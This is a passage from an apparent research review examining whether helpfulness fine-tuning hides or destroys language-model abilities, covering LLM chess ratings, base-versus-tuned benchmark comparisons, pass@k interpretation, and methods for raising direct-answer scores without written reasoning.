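The imitation account predicts that result, since absurd moves are evidence of weak players. Carlini also offers another explanation, that strange moves disrupt the model's internal record of the board. Similarly, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that the chat version of GPT-3.5 chose markedly better moves in games between strong players than in games between weak ones. Yet removing an instruction to play at 2000 Elo made hardly any difference. If the model adjusts to the players' level, it seems to respond more to the moves than to a stated rating. It may also choose better moves in strong games just because those positions are more familiar.

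They would be more familiar because of OpenAI's training data. According to an OpenAI paper cited by Willison (2024) in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, GPT-4's pretraining data included recorded chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. This may explain why other companies' models of the time couldn't play. It also fits the results of a 2024 test of 13 models by the blogger Dynomight, summarised in *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*. The instruct model was far ahead, and other companies' model families showed no comparable gap between base and chat versions. That is to be expected if their base models couldn't play chess, because later training would have had no chess ability to hide. A commenter objected that Dynomight had given the base models a prompt written for assistants, which could have lowered their scores.

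Good training data cannot explain why GPT-4 played worse than the instruct model, unless the instruct model was trained on even more chess. Some people suspected it was, including a commenter on dynomight's post who noted that an OpenAI employee had been fine-tuning models on chess games. The commenter guessed that the instruct model's training included that data, but nobody outside the company could check.

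Illegal moves account for a good part of the gap, and they exaggerate the difference in skill. In the fine-tuning study, the best chat prompts produced an illegal move about 5% of the time, against 0.25% or less for the instruct model. If a single illegal move loses the game and the errors are independent, a player with a 5% error rate gets through 40 moves only 13% of the time, compared with 90% for a player with a 0.25% error rate. Yet the study found no reliable difference in move quality between the best chat prompts and the instruct model, measured by how much each move worsened the position in Stockfish's evaluation. A rating based on complete games would have shown a huge difference despite the similar move quality.

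The same study tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the chat model on its own best moves under several prompts. When the prompt gave the game record in one block, the fine-tuned models came to play similarly. They remained clearly worse when each move was a separate message, although the information was the same. None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as reliably as the instruct model.

*fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* suggests that either the chat format or the chat training was "robustly crippling performance". Commenters replied that the training might have been too short, that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and that an unlucky random starting point can ruin a run. In another attempt, about 100 examples reportedly brought the chat model up to the instruct model's level. That would be evidence against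 robust crippling, but the report comes from a commenter's reading of a social media post. The prompts also differed. The instruct model's prompt had a header announcing a world championship game between two grandmasters, and the chat model's had no header, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

Prompting produced the clearest recovery. Willison reports that Dynomight got GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model in 2024, to play almost as well as the instruct model. The two most helpful changes were including three examples of a game record with a valid next move and having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Three examples can't teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that instruction tuning destroys it. In the fine-tuning study, adding three sample moves without any games made the chat model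 much worse, so someone who had tried only that prompt might have concluded that examples don't help.

The result is harder to interpret because repeating the moves could help GPT-4o in two ways. It puts an unbroken game record directly before the next move, as in the pretraining data, which supports the idea that the chat format was hiding the ability. But writing out the moves also gives the model more computation before it answers. The result is good evidence of hidden chess ability, but not of how well GPT-4o could play if it had to name its move immediately.

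### How models play now

This no longer describes the strongest models. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped its chess leaderboard in early 2026, well above the previous generation, and described their written reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes models released up to November 2026. Its scale follows the ratings of the chess site Lichess, and a program that plays random moves is fixed at 400.

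| Model | Rating | Legal on first attempt | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 98.2% | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 1072 | 99.7% | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 645 | 97.5% | 68 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | 83.5% | 211 |
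| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | −500 | 47.8% | 299 |

The ratings at the top are rough because some are based on a dozen games. Those at the bottom mostly reflect illegal moves. chessbenchllm allows one retry and then counts the game as lost, so a model can finish far below a random player that always moves legally.

OpenAI's o3 is rated 1334 on this list, but other tests give very different numbers. Chessdom (2025) reports an estimated human rating of 1686 from a Kaggle competition with text input and no tools. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives o3, on its low reasoning setting, 758 in a test where the model has to choose its actions through a conversation. The scales and settings differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a spread of more than 900 points is a reason not to treat any one of them as the model's chess ability.

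The 2023 instruct model, rated 1643, is still the highest-rated model on the chessbenchllm list that doesn't reason before it moves. GPT-5.2 is rated 645 without reasoning and gains 427 points from its reasoning mode. The instruct model shows that a language model can play far better than 645 without any written steps. GPT-5.2 may have learned less chess, in which case 645 could be close to its limit without reasoning. Or it may have a large direct-answer shortfall, and some of the gain may only make up for that. GPT-4o apparently had such a shortfall, since it was rated −53 under this list's standard prompt but played close to the instruct model's level under Dynomight's. Nobody can tell from the ratings which explanation fits GPT-5.2. The first thing to try would be a prompt with a plain game record and a few examples, still with no reasoning allowed.

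## Whether helpfulness-tuned models score below their base models

A more direct test than the chess comparison is to give the same questions to a base model and to the assistant fine-tuned from it. If the assistant scores lower, and the test treats both models alike, fine-tuning has hidden or destroyed something the questions require. The assistant may still have unused ability even if it scores as high or higher.

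### The early record

In their 2022 study of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its tuned versions on public benchmarks and found clear losses after tuning, which they called an "alignment tax". They had prioritized helpfulness to the user in their training data, so safety training is an unlikely cause. The table gives their results for the largest model on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuADv2 and DROP, and on French-to-English translation. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer, up to a maximum of 100.

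| Benchmark | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Tuned | Tuned, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | none | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| SQuADv2 | several | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | none | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP | several | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| Translation | none | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| Translation | several | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

The last column shows the results of a partial fix, in which the team mixed updates on ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning. A heavier penalty for moving away from the original model worked less well. On the smallest model, even 100 times the usual weight did not undo the losses. Tuning without the fix did not lower every score. On a test of whether one passage implies another, it raised the score by 14 points when the prompt had no examples.

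After the repair, the tuned model was still 12 points behind GPT-3 on DROP without solved examples, but only 2 points behind with them. A few examples can't teach a model to read a passage or compare numbers, so most of the ability must have survived. Some of the gap may only reflect how the model words its answers. One DROP passage lists the age groups in a city and asks which had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that put those words in a full sentence would be right but would lose more than half the credit, because most of its words would not match.

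These were all direct answers. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure chain-of-thought scores, so the effect on the reasoning gain is unknown.

A year later, tuning made almost no difference to GPT-4's average. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and the tuned version 74.0%. Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. The drop on AP Calculus BC, an American school exam, from 66.7% to 57.8% is weak evidence that tuning hid mathematical ability. The exam had 45 questions, so the tuned model got 26 right instead of 30. Even if it lost those four answers and gained none, chance could explain the drop. Four changes that are each equally likely to be a gain or a loss will all go the same way one time in eight, and there were 28 exams in which to find such a drop.

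Scores on other mathematics exams rose after tuning. The score on AMC 12, a school competition, rose from 20% to 32%, which is three more questions out of 25. Across all six mathematics and statistics exams, the base and tuned versions each answered 142 of 233 questions correctly, based on converting the percentages into numbers of questions.

A tuned model can match its base model's total score and still fail some questions that the base model solved, if it solves as many others that the base model failed. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these losses and gains separately. Instruction tuning produced moderate to large gains on mathematics and logic, and low to moderate forgetting overall, meaning that some questions went from right to wrong. Determining whether the model lost those answers or only stopped giving them would take a recovery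 test, because the counts don't distinguish the two.

The GPT-4 exams also measured only chain-of-thought answers. OpenAI formatted the prompt as an answer key with five solved problems, and the model wrote an explanation of up to 512 tokens before choosing an option. If tuning had lowered only GPT-4's direct-answer scores, the exams would not have shown it.

### Confidence after tuning

Tuning did change how much probability GPT-4 put on its answers. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, for example, about 70% of them are right. OpenAI found that the base version was well calibrated on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and that the tuned version was much less so. Accuracy need not fall when calibration gets worse, because it depends only on which option gets the highest probability.

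Information about uncertainty may survive fine-tuning in a distorted form. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models looked badly calibrated, but the same adjustment for every task largely fixed the problem. It divides the logarithm of each probability by 2.5, then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes about 76%. A single number can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so the tuned models must still have distinguished likely answers from doubtful ones. According to the paper, heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no such adjustment can repair.

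That may have happened to GPT-4. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after an adjustment of this kind. But in *SuperHF* (2023), reinforcement learning from human feedback slightly reduced the calibration error of the base model LLaMA, from 0.0212 to 0.0162. It made calibration worse when applied to an instruction-tuned model.

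Overconfidence can lower a model's score when a test allows several attempts. A model that gives one answer a 95% probability will mostly repeat it, while a model that gives it 76% will produce a different answer about a quarter of the time, and so has more chances to reach the right answer when its most likely one is wrong.

### A study with 20 attempts per problem

The largest reported losses come from *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight base models and their tuned versions, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. The researchers measured pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 sampled answers is correct. The table shows the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, when both used a chain of thought. Math-500 is a set of 500 competition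 problems, which the researchers graded with two programs.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
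| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

With no worked examples in the prompt, the five largest tuned models scored 27 to 33 points below their base versions on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. With eight worked examples, the tuned model scored higher in four pairs and the base model in the other four. The base model's largest lead in this setting was for Llama3-70B, where it scored 95.4% and the tuned model scored 91.5%. On Math-500, tuning helped the small models most, raising Llama3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2% under the standard grader.

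Munjal and colleagues suggest that the tuned models rely on prompting patterns rather than intrinsic reasoning. But eight examples can't teach a model school mathematics. If the tuned Llama3-70B solves 91.5% of the problems with examples and 58.2% without, most of the difference is ability that the chain-of-thought score, measured without examples, fails to capture. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning or the test caused that shortfall.

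The tuned models' scores without examples are strange. The smallest tuned model solved 85% of the problems, while Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, solved 68%. Llama3-70B scored 58% from 20 attempts, yet Mehrafarin and Konstas measured an ordinary accuracy of 85% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller assistant.

One possible cause is the output format. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, and a program repaired malformed output. The base models could write freely, and a small language model picked out their answers. The eight examples may have helped the tuned models mainly with the format.

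Munjal and colleagues also sampled answers differently from the two groups of models. For a base model, they took the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each with the most probable text, so every attempt began differently. For a tuned model, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of 0.05 raises the odds between any two tokens to the 20th power. A token that was twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely. The tuned model's 20 attempts must therefore often have been nearly identical.

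The difference in sampling methods was partly deliberate. Munjal and colleagues wanted to know whether tuned models would still beat base models that used a stronger sampling method, and they left a matched comparison to future work. Their results show that a base model with good sampling can beat an assistant with poor sampling, but not that it would win if both used the same method.

The choice of grader accounts for most of the losses on Math-500. Under Math-Verify, Qwen3-14B's deficit shrank from 10.8 points to 0.8, and Qwen3-8B's from 12.4 to zero. No tuned model was more than 0.8 points (four of the 500 problems) behind its base model under that grader. Neither grader is reliable. Math-Verify failed to recognise two ways of typesetting ¼ as the same number, and both graders rejected the answer "C" because the reference answer was "(C)". The JSON format may have lowered the tuned models'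 scores further, because JSON gives a special meaning to the backslash, which also begins every LaTeX command.

Munjal and colleagues also report that tuned models did much worse on versions of the Math-500 problems altered to defeat memorised solution templates. Kimi-K2's score fell from 94.2% to 76.3% under the standard grader. The paper doesn't include base-model scores on these problems, so the fall can't be attributed to tuning, and the altered problems may just be harder.

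Their third benchmark, MedCalc, consists of about 1,000 clinical calculations, and the results appear to contain errors. Without examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of seven categories and overall scores of 61.89% and 62.08%. Such close agreement is unlikely for models from different developers. The base version of Llama3-3B also scores 10 points higher than the base version of Llama3-70B. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B with one example has the same score in every category as the base version of Qwen3-8B with none.

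Munjal and colleagues tested models on MedCalc with and without an instruction to think step by step, the comparison that matters most for reasoning gains. The instruction raised the tuned Kimi-K2 from 38.0% to 70.1%. Its base version scored 76.2% both times, and every other base model's two scores also match to the second decimal, perhaps because one run was used for both conditions. Whatever the reason, the figures can't show that base models gain less from a chain of thought than tuned models do.

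Munjal and colleagues make no causal claim about instruction tuning. Their tuned models are released assistants, so even a fair test would not show which kind of training was responsible for any difference in scores.

### What pass@k can say about ability

Suppose each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is then

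1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a set of 20 attempts contains a correct answer 64% of the time. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% with any number of attempts. Model B has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so it scores 10% with one attempt and 88% with 20. B scores far higher on pass@20, but A is the better choice for a user who wants one answer.

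B's correct answers are useful only to someone who can recognise them, and in pass@k the grader recognises them using the answer key. This breaks the rule about settling the method first, so pass@20 does not estimate the best chain-of-thought score, c*. Taking the most common of the 20 answers would be fairer because it needs no key. B might do badly with this method, because a wrong answer could easily appear more often than the right one.

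A high pass@k is good evidence of ability when the answer is hard to guess. If one of 20 programs passes a thorough set of tests, the model can write such a program, though not reliably. But random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@20 of 99.7%, and a model can reach a correct final number through wrong steps. A low pass@k is weak evidence against ability when the attempts are nearly identical, because the model has effectively tried only once.

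Guessing may explain part of the MedCalc results. Clinical scores for risk, severity and diagnosis are often small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts will often include the right one by luck. The base models' attempts vary more, so luck would help them more, mostly in those categories. With one example in the prompt, Kimi-K2's base version led its tuned version by 1.7 points on physical measurements and by 35 points on diagnosis, where it scored 100%. Llama3-70B's base version led by 12 and 42 points in the same two categories.

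Fine-tuning can also lower pass@k while raising single-attempt accuracy. If it shifts probability from many possible answers to one that is usually right, the first attempt improves but further attempts add less. A tuned model that scores below its base model at pass@20 may therefore give less varied answers without being less able. Comparing both models' scores at one attempt and at 20, with the same sampling settings, would help show whether the tuned model lost variety or ability.

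### A comparison on direct answers

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately base and tuned models estimate statistics about the American population when they answer without written reasoning. One question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers take the probabilities the model gives to the two letters and rescale them to add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.01 and B of 0.03, the model's estimate is 25%, which they compare with survey data.

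The rescaling makes the comparison fairer to a base model. It doesn't matter if the model would most likely have continued with something other than a letter, because only the ratio between the letters counts. The score for each task is

100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of an uninformed guess),

or zero if this is negative.

Across 94 tasks, the tuned version scored at least as high as its base version in all five pairs of models. Tuning often raised a task's score from zero. It lowered scores less often, mostly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. If helpfulness fine-tuning generally suppressed what models can say without reasoning, these scores should have fallen. The task depends on sensible probabilities, so the damage to GPT-4's calibration was another reason to expect lower scores.

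The result is weak evidence because the scores were so low. The best models averaged 17 out of 100 on these tasks, or 33 when asked for the probability directly. On a subset of the tasks, always giving the average rate for the whole population would have scored 46. The scoring rule also favours tuning, because tuning can raise but not lower the score on a task where the base model scores zero. The tasks test knowledge of statistics, so the results may be a poor guide to the multi-step problems where a chain of thought helps most.

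### Why a base model's score is hard to interpret

Chan and colleagues use the term "instruction-following confound" for the doubt about whether a base model is attempting the question. They tested 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. One prompt was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. Another began with the same sentence but continued "Sam made dinner. Therefore,". It does not follow that Ann had lunch, since Sam might have made dinner anyway.

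Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models usually completed both kinds with the half of the opening sentence that had not yet been repeated. Chan and colleagues explain that a model can do this simply by picking the name that has appeared only once, then copying the words that followed it. Such a model would get a high score for logic on a test made up only of valid arguments.

The experiment is good evidence that a base model's correct conclusions can come from copying. It doesn't show that the models couldn't tell valid arguments from invalid ones, because the researchers looked only at the most probable continuation of a prompt that never asked for a valid conclusion. They also didn't test any assistants, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning reduces the copying.

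The confound makes it hard to interpret an assistant's gain over its base model. Llama3-3B's 38-point rise on Math-500 could mean that tuning improved its mathematics, or that the base model often wrote something other than a solution. Chan and colleagues accept that base-model benchmarks are useful for tracking a model's development, but say researchers cannot easily separate these two kinds of improvement. A base model's lead is harder to explain this way, because sometimes not attempting the question should lower its score. A large lead therefore points either to a real shortfall in the assistant or to a test that favours the base model.

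Solved examples in the prompt reduce the problem, because a correct answer is then the natural continuation. Chan and colleagues consider this an imperfect control, since a model may copy only the examples' format or how often each answer appears, but it is still much better than a bare question. OpenAI's answer-key prompt gave GPT-4's base version five solved problems to continue from, so its near-tie with the tuned version is more informative than a comparison on bare questions would be. Testing both versions with a similar key that gives answers without reasoning would show whether tuning lowers direct-answer scores.

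## Whether the direct-answer score understates what the model can do

If a model's direct-answer score falls further below its best than its chain-of-thought score does, written reasoning looks more useful than it is. One way to check is to raise the direct score without letting the model write any steps, and see how much the gain from written reasoning shrinks. Researchers have tried to raise the direct score by changing the prompt, training the model further, and altering its hidden states.

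### Large gains without helpfulness fine-tuning

The main objection to blaming helpfulness fine-tuning for low direct-answer scores is that models without it also gain a lot from a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 540B, a Google base model with no helpfulness fine-tuning, on GSM8K. It solved 17.9% of the problems when the prompt included eight example problems with bare answers, and 56.9% when the examples included worked solutions, a gain of 39 points. Helpfulness fine-tuning can't have lowered PaLM's direct score.

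The gain also varied widely with model size. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM lost 0.8 points with a chain of thought, while the 62-billion version gained 20.3. All three were base models, so something other than helpfulness fine-tuning must explain the variation.

GPT-3 175B rose from 15.6% to 46.9% in the same tests, a gain of 31.3 points. Wei and colleagues presumed that this version was an InstructGPT model. If so, a tuned model gained less than the largest PaLM. But the two models also differed in developer, size and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about tuning.

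The PaLM result shows that a large gain doesn't require helpfulness fine-tuning, but the tuning could still make an assistant's gain larger. PaLM's 17.9% may not be the best it could do with direct answers, since a base model can also score below its ability. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues increased the number of answer-only examples from 8 to 16, but direct scores did not improve enough to match the chain-of-thought scores.

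### Asking for the reasoning after the answer

A chain-of-thought prompt might help by getting the model to use relevant knowledge, even if the written steps did nothing. To test this, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer in each example, so the model had to answer before writing any steps of its own.

Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help on GSM8K. LaMDA 137B, a Google model built for dialogue, scored 6.1% with this order, 6.5% with bare answers and 14.3% with the reasoning first. On eight other tasks, putting the answer first and the reasoning after it changed the score by between -5.8 and +3.5 points compared with bare answers. The largest loss, from 5.8% to zero, was on a task that asks for the last letters of two words. LaMDA scored 77.5% on that task with the reasoning first.

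Two other controls failed to reproduce the gain on GSM8K. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and 5.4% when it wrote only the equation before its answer. On SVAMP, a set of word problems that need fewer steps, writing only the equation raised accuracy from 29.5% to 35.1%, close to the 36.7% with full reasoning. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are too hard to turn into an equation without reasoning in words first.

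Their example is a player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, since the equation equals 9, which happens to be the correct total. With a chain of thought, it worked out 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4.

Sin and colleagues got a more positive result from tuned models in 2026. Their direct prompt gave three solved examples and told the model to state the final answer immediately. Adding "and justify your answer" to that prompt raised accuracy in about 85% of 117 settings. The model wrote the justification after the answer, so the justification can't have changed the answer, and a user can stop the model before it writes one.

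Sin and colleagues use this result to separate the effect of the instruction to reason from the effect of the written steps. Let x be the question, δ the instruction, c the steps and y the answer. A direct answer comes from P(y | x), and an answer after a chain of thought comes from P(y | x, δ, c). Most researchers credit the whole gain to the steps, even though the instruction was added too. Asking the model to justify its answer afterwards keeps an instruction but leaves out c, so any improvement must come from the instruction.

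The distinction is useful, but Sin and colleagues did not measure how much of an ordinary chain-of-thought gain comes from the instruction and how much comes from the written steps. Their instruction asks for a justification after the answer, which may affect the model differently from an instruction to think first. To measure this, they would need to give the model the usual instruction to think step by step and then prevent it from writing the steps.

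They attribute the improvement to language models computing information for later tokens while producing the current one. If a model has to justify its answer next, it may do some of the work for the justification early enough to improve the answer. To test this, they asked three models for a summary or a statement of confidence instead of a justification. The table shows average accuracy, with the direct column calculated from the same three models' results.

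| Benchmark | Direct | Answer, then summary | Answer, then confidence | Answer, then justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.77% | 20.24% | 21.05% | 21.76% |
| GPQA | 33.71% | 32.59% | 34.53% | 35.88% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.61% | 43.54% | 44.40% | 45.26% |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro of questions in many subjects with up to ten options. Asking for a justification helped most on all three benchmarks, as the explanation predicts. But on MMLU-Pro, asking only for a summary produced more than half of the improvement, so a large part of that improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. Most of the MMLU-Pro improvement also came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 9.7 points when asked for a justification, while the other two gained 0.1 and 1.1.

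### Why the two results are hard to compare

Wei's control and the 2026 study nearly agree on GSM8K, although they seem to conflict. Across the ten open models that Sin and colleagues tested, asking for a justification changed GSM8K accuracy by an average of only 0.1 points, and four of the models got worse. The large improvements came on other benchmarks, such as a 15-point rise on GPQA for Qwen3.5 9B. Wei and colleagues did not test any similar benchmarks.

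The studies also used different methods, and their models were four years apart. Wei and colleagues showed the model examples with reasoning after the answer, while Sin and colleagues added an instruction. Tuned models are also better at following instructions, so they might respond more to any added request. The fact that asking for a justification helps them therefore doesn't establish that the request recovers an ability that tuning had hidden.

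Earlier experiments with explanations are inconclusive. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that placing explanations after the answers in a prompt's examples could improve accuracy, depending on the model's size and the explanations' quality. This suggests that Wei's negative result doesn't hold for every model and task.

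*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) reports that explanations substantially improved accuracy only for text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues tested. Explanations helped the other models less or lowered their accuracy. This would fit a benefit from tuning, but it could equally come from other differences between the models. A better experiment would give a base model and the assistant fine-tuned from it the same questions, with and without a request for a justification.

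### Steering a hidden state towards the answer

In the steering experiment described earlier, Mehrafarin and Konstas raised Llama 3.1 8B's direct score from 46% to 85%, the largest reported rise. With steering, Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both directly and with a chain of thought.

The method depends on the answer key, and the details show how much this matters. About 17% of the hidden states that Mehrafarin and Konstas copied from a chain of thought into the direct run led to the correct answer. They averaged these states to get c⁺ and the others to get c⁻, then turned the direct run's hidden state towards

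c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

On a true-or-false question that the model would otherwise get wrong, any copied state that flips the answer counts as successful, even if that state has nothing to do with reasoning. The average of such states could just push the model towards "true" or "false".

The results for c⁻ suggest that the directions partly encode the answer itself. When Mehrafarin and Konstas steered Llama towards c⁻ alone, it scored 7% on a set of true-or-false expressions, where guessing would score about 50%. It scored 11% or less on five of the six tasks with two possible answers. If the directions only controlled whether the model reasoned, steering towards c⁻ should have left it guessing. However, some of the errors may have been responses with no readable answer, which Mehrafarin and Konstas also counted as wrong.

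Flipping between two options can't explain the result on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. The steered model scored 86% there, about the same as its chain-of-thought score of 85%, but it wrote out intermediate sums. Across all 25 tasks, it wrote about 19 tokens on average, compared with about one for an ordinary direct answer. On the arithmetic tasks, steering seems to have produced a short chain of thought.

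A direction averaged over a whole task is a fairer test because it can't contain the answer to each question. It left Llama's average accuracy at 46%, but raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 32% and on a set of long arithmetic expressions from 0% to 48%. Qwen 2.5 7B also improved on both tasks, from 20% to 44% on GSM8K and from 2% to 44% on the arithmetic expressions.

These improvements show that the models could do more than they did with the direct prompt. But GSM8K and the arithmetic expressions are also the tasks on which the individually steered models wrote out their working. The shared direction may mostly have made the models do the same, in which case the improvements are little evidence of what they can do without written steps.

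### Models trained to answer directly

If assistants do badly at direct answers because the format is unfamiliar, training them on bare answers should help. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this test in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the GSM8K dataset. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family on the dataset's training problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

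The 15-point difference probably exaggerates the value of written steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to use a calculator that filled in the results of sums as the model wrote them, so it gave no help to a model that wrote no sums.

Training on bare answers may also be a poor way to teach a model to answer directly, because the model learns whether its final number was right but not how to reach it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found that it works better to start with written steps and remove them gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. Training then removes the first token of the working, continues until the model has adapted, and repeats this until no working is left.

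With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. With ordinary training on answers alone, the same model reached 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones. A model that fails after direct training may therefore still be able to learn the task without written steps.

On GSM8K the improvement was smaller and depended on the model. The figures below are accuracies after training.

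| Model | Bare answers only | Steps gradually removed | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Gradually removing written steps during training reduced the gain they give over direct answers from 30 points to 17 for Mistral 7B, but only from 46 to 43 for Phi-3. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-2, which scored 19.1% after training on bare answers, 30.1% with gradual removal and 42.7% with written steps.

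Deng and colleagues used about 378,000 training problems, enough to teach a model a great deal. Their results show what a network can learn to do without written steps, which may be much more than it could do before that training. These scores are therefore not estimates of d*, the best direct score a model could reach with prompts and light training.

However, heavy training on bare answers tests whether direct scores are low only because the format is unfamiliar. Xu, Huang and colleagues (*Sep-Latent*, 2026) trained the assistant version of Llama 3.2 1B on a GSM8K training set of about 385,000 problems. It scored 28.8% after training on bare answers and 56.2% after training with written steps. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports 32.98% and 60.20% for the same model. Both differences are about 27 points. The format was no longer unfamiliar after hundreds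 of thousands of bare answers, so something else must explain the remaining gain.

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama to reason without words. The model fed about five of its hidden states back into itself before answering and scored 56.8%, as high as with written steps. The network runs several more times before it responds, so this is not a direct answer in the usual sense. The result is some evidence that the remaining gain comes from additional sequential computation, which doesn't require written words.

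Some prompted scores also look low compared with those of trained models. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 9% to 14% on GSM8K with direct prompts, while Llama 3.2 1B, with an eighth as many parameters, reached about 30% after training. The larger model could very probably learn to do at least as well, but it is unclear how much of that improvement would be elicitation and how much would be new learning.

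GPT-3.5 is a more extreme case. Deng and colleagues gave it five examples with answers but no reasoning, and it solved 3% of GSM8K, less than GPT-2 Small did after training on such answers. The older GPT-3 scored 15.6% in the 2022 tests. GPT-3.5's lower score would fit the idea that OpenAI's later fine-tuning hid some ability to answer directly, but the two teams' different prompts or other differences in the models' training could also explain it.

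Much lighter training has little effect on direct GSM8K scores. Sin and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on about 3,500 mathematics problems, training them only on the justifications that followed the answers. This changed GSM8K accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.8 points compared with the justification prompt alone. In a separate test, training on both answers and justifications gave lower accuracy than training on justifications alone in all nine settings, so more training on bare answers does not always improve accuracy.

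### How much smaller the gain becomes

Asking Llama 3.1 8B for a justification after its answer raised its direct-answer score on GSM8K from 11.45% to 13.65%. That 2.2-point increase is small compared with the chain-of-thought gain, which was about 60 points in Kurtulush's tests and 76 in those of Mehrafarin and Konstas. Correcting for it would reduce the gain by 3% or 4%. Llama's improvement was the largest among the ten open models, so the correction would usually be smaller for the others. Other changes to the prompt, such as repeating the question, might raise direct-answer scores further.

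On MMLU-Pro, the same request raised Llama's score from 27.47% to 37.17%. If Llama scored 50% with a chain of thought (a hypothetical figure), the gain from reasoning would fall from about 23 points to 13. A correction that hardly matters for school mathematics could therefore remove much of the apparent benefit of reasoning on a multiple-choice test. However, Llama's rise of 9.7 points was by far the largest among the ten open models, and the next largest was 1.7 points.

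None of these studies isolates the effect of helpfulness fine-tuning. PaLM and GPT-2 weren't fine-tuned for helpfulness, and the researchers who tested assistants didn't give the same tests to the corresponding base models. The corrections show how much a direct-answer score can rise, but not whether helpfulness fine-tuning had lowered it.

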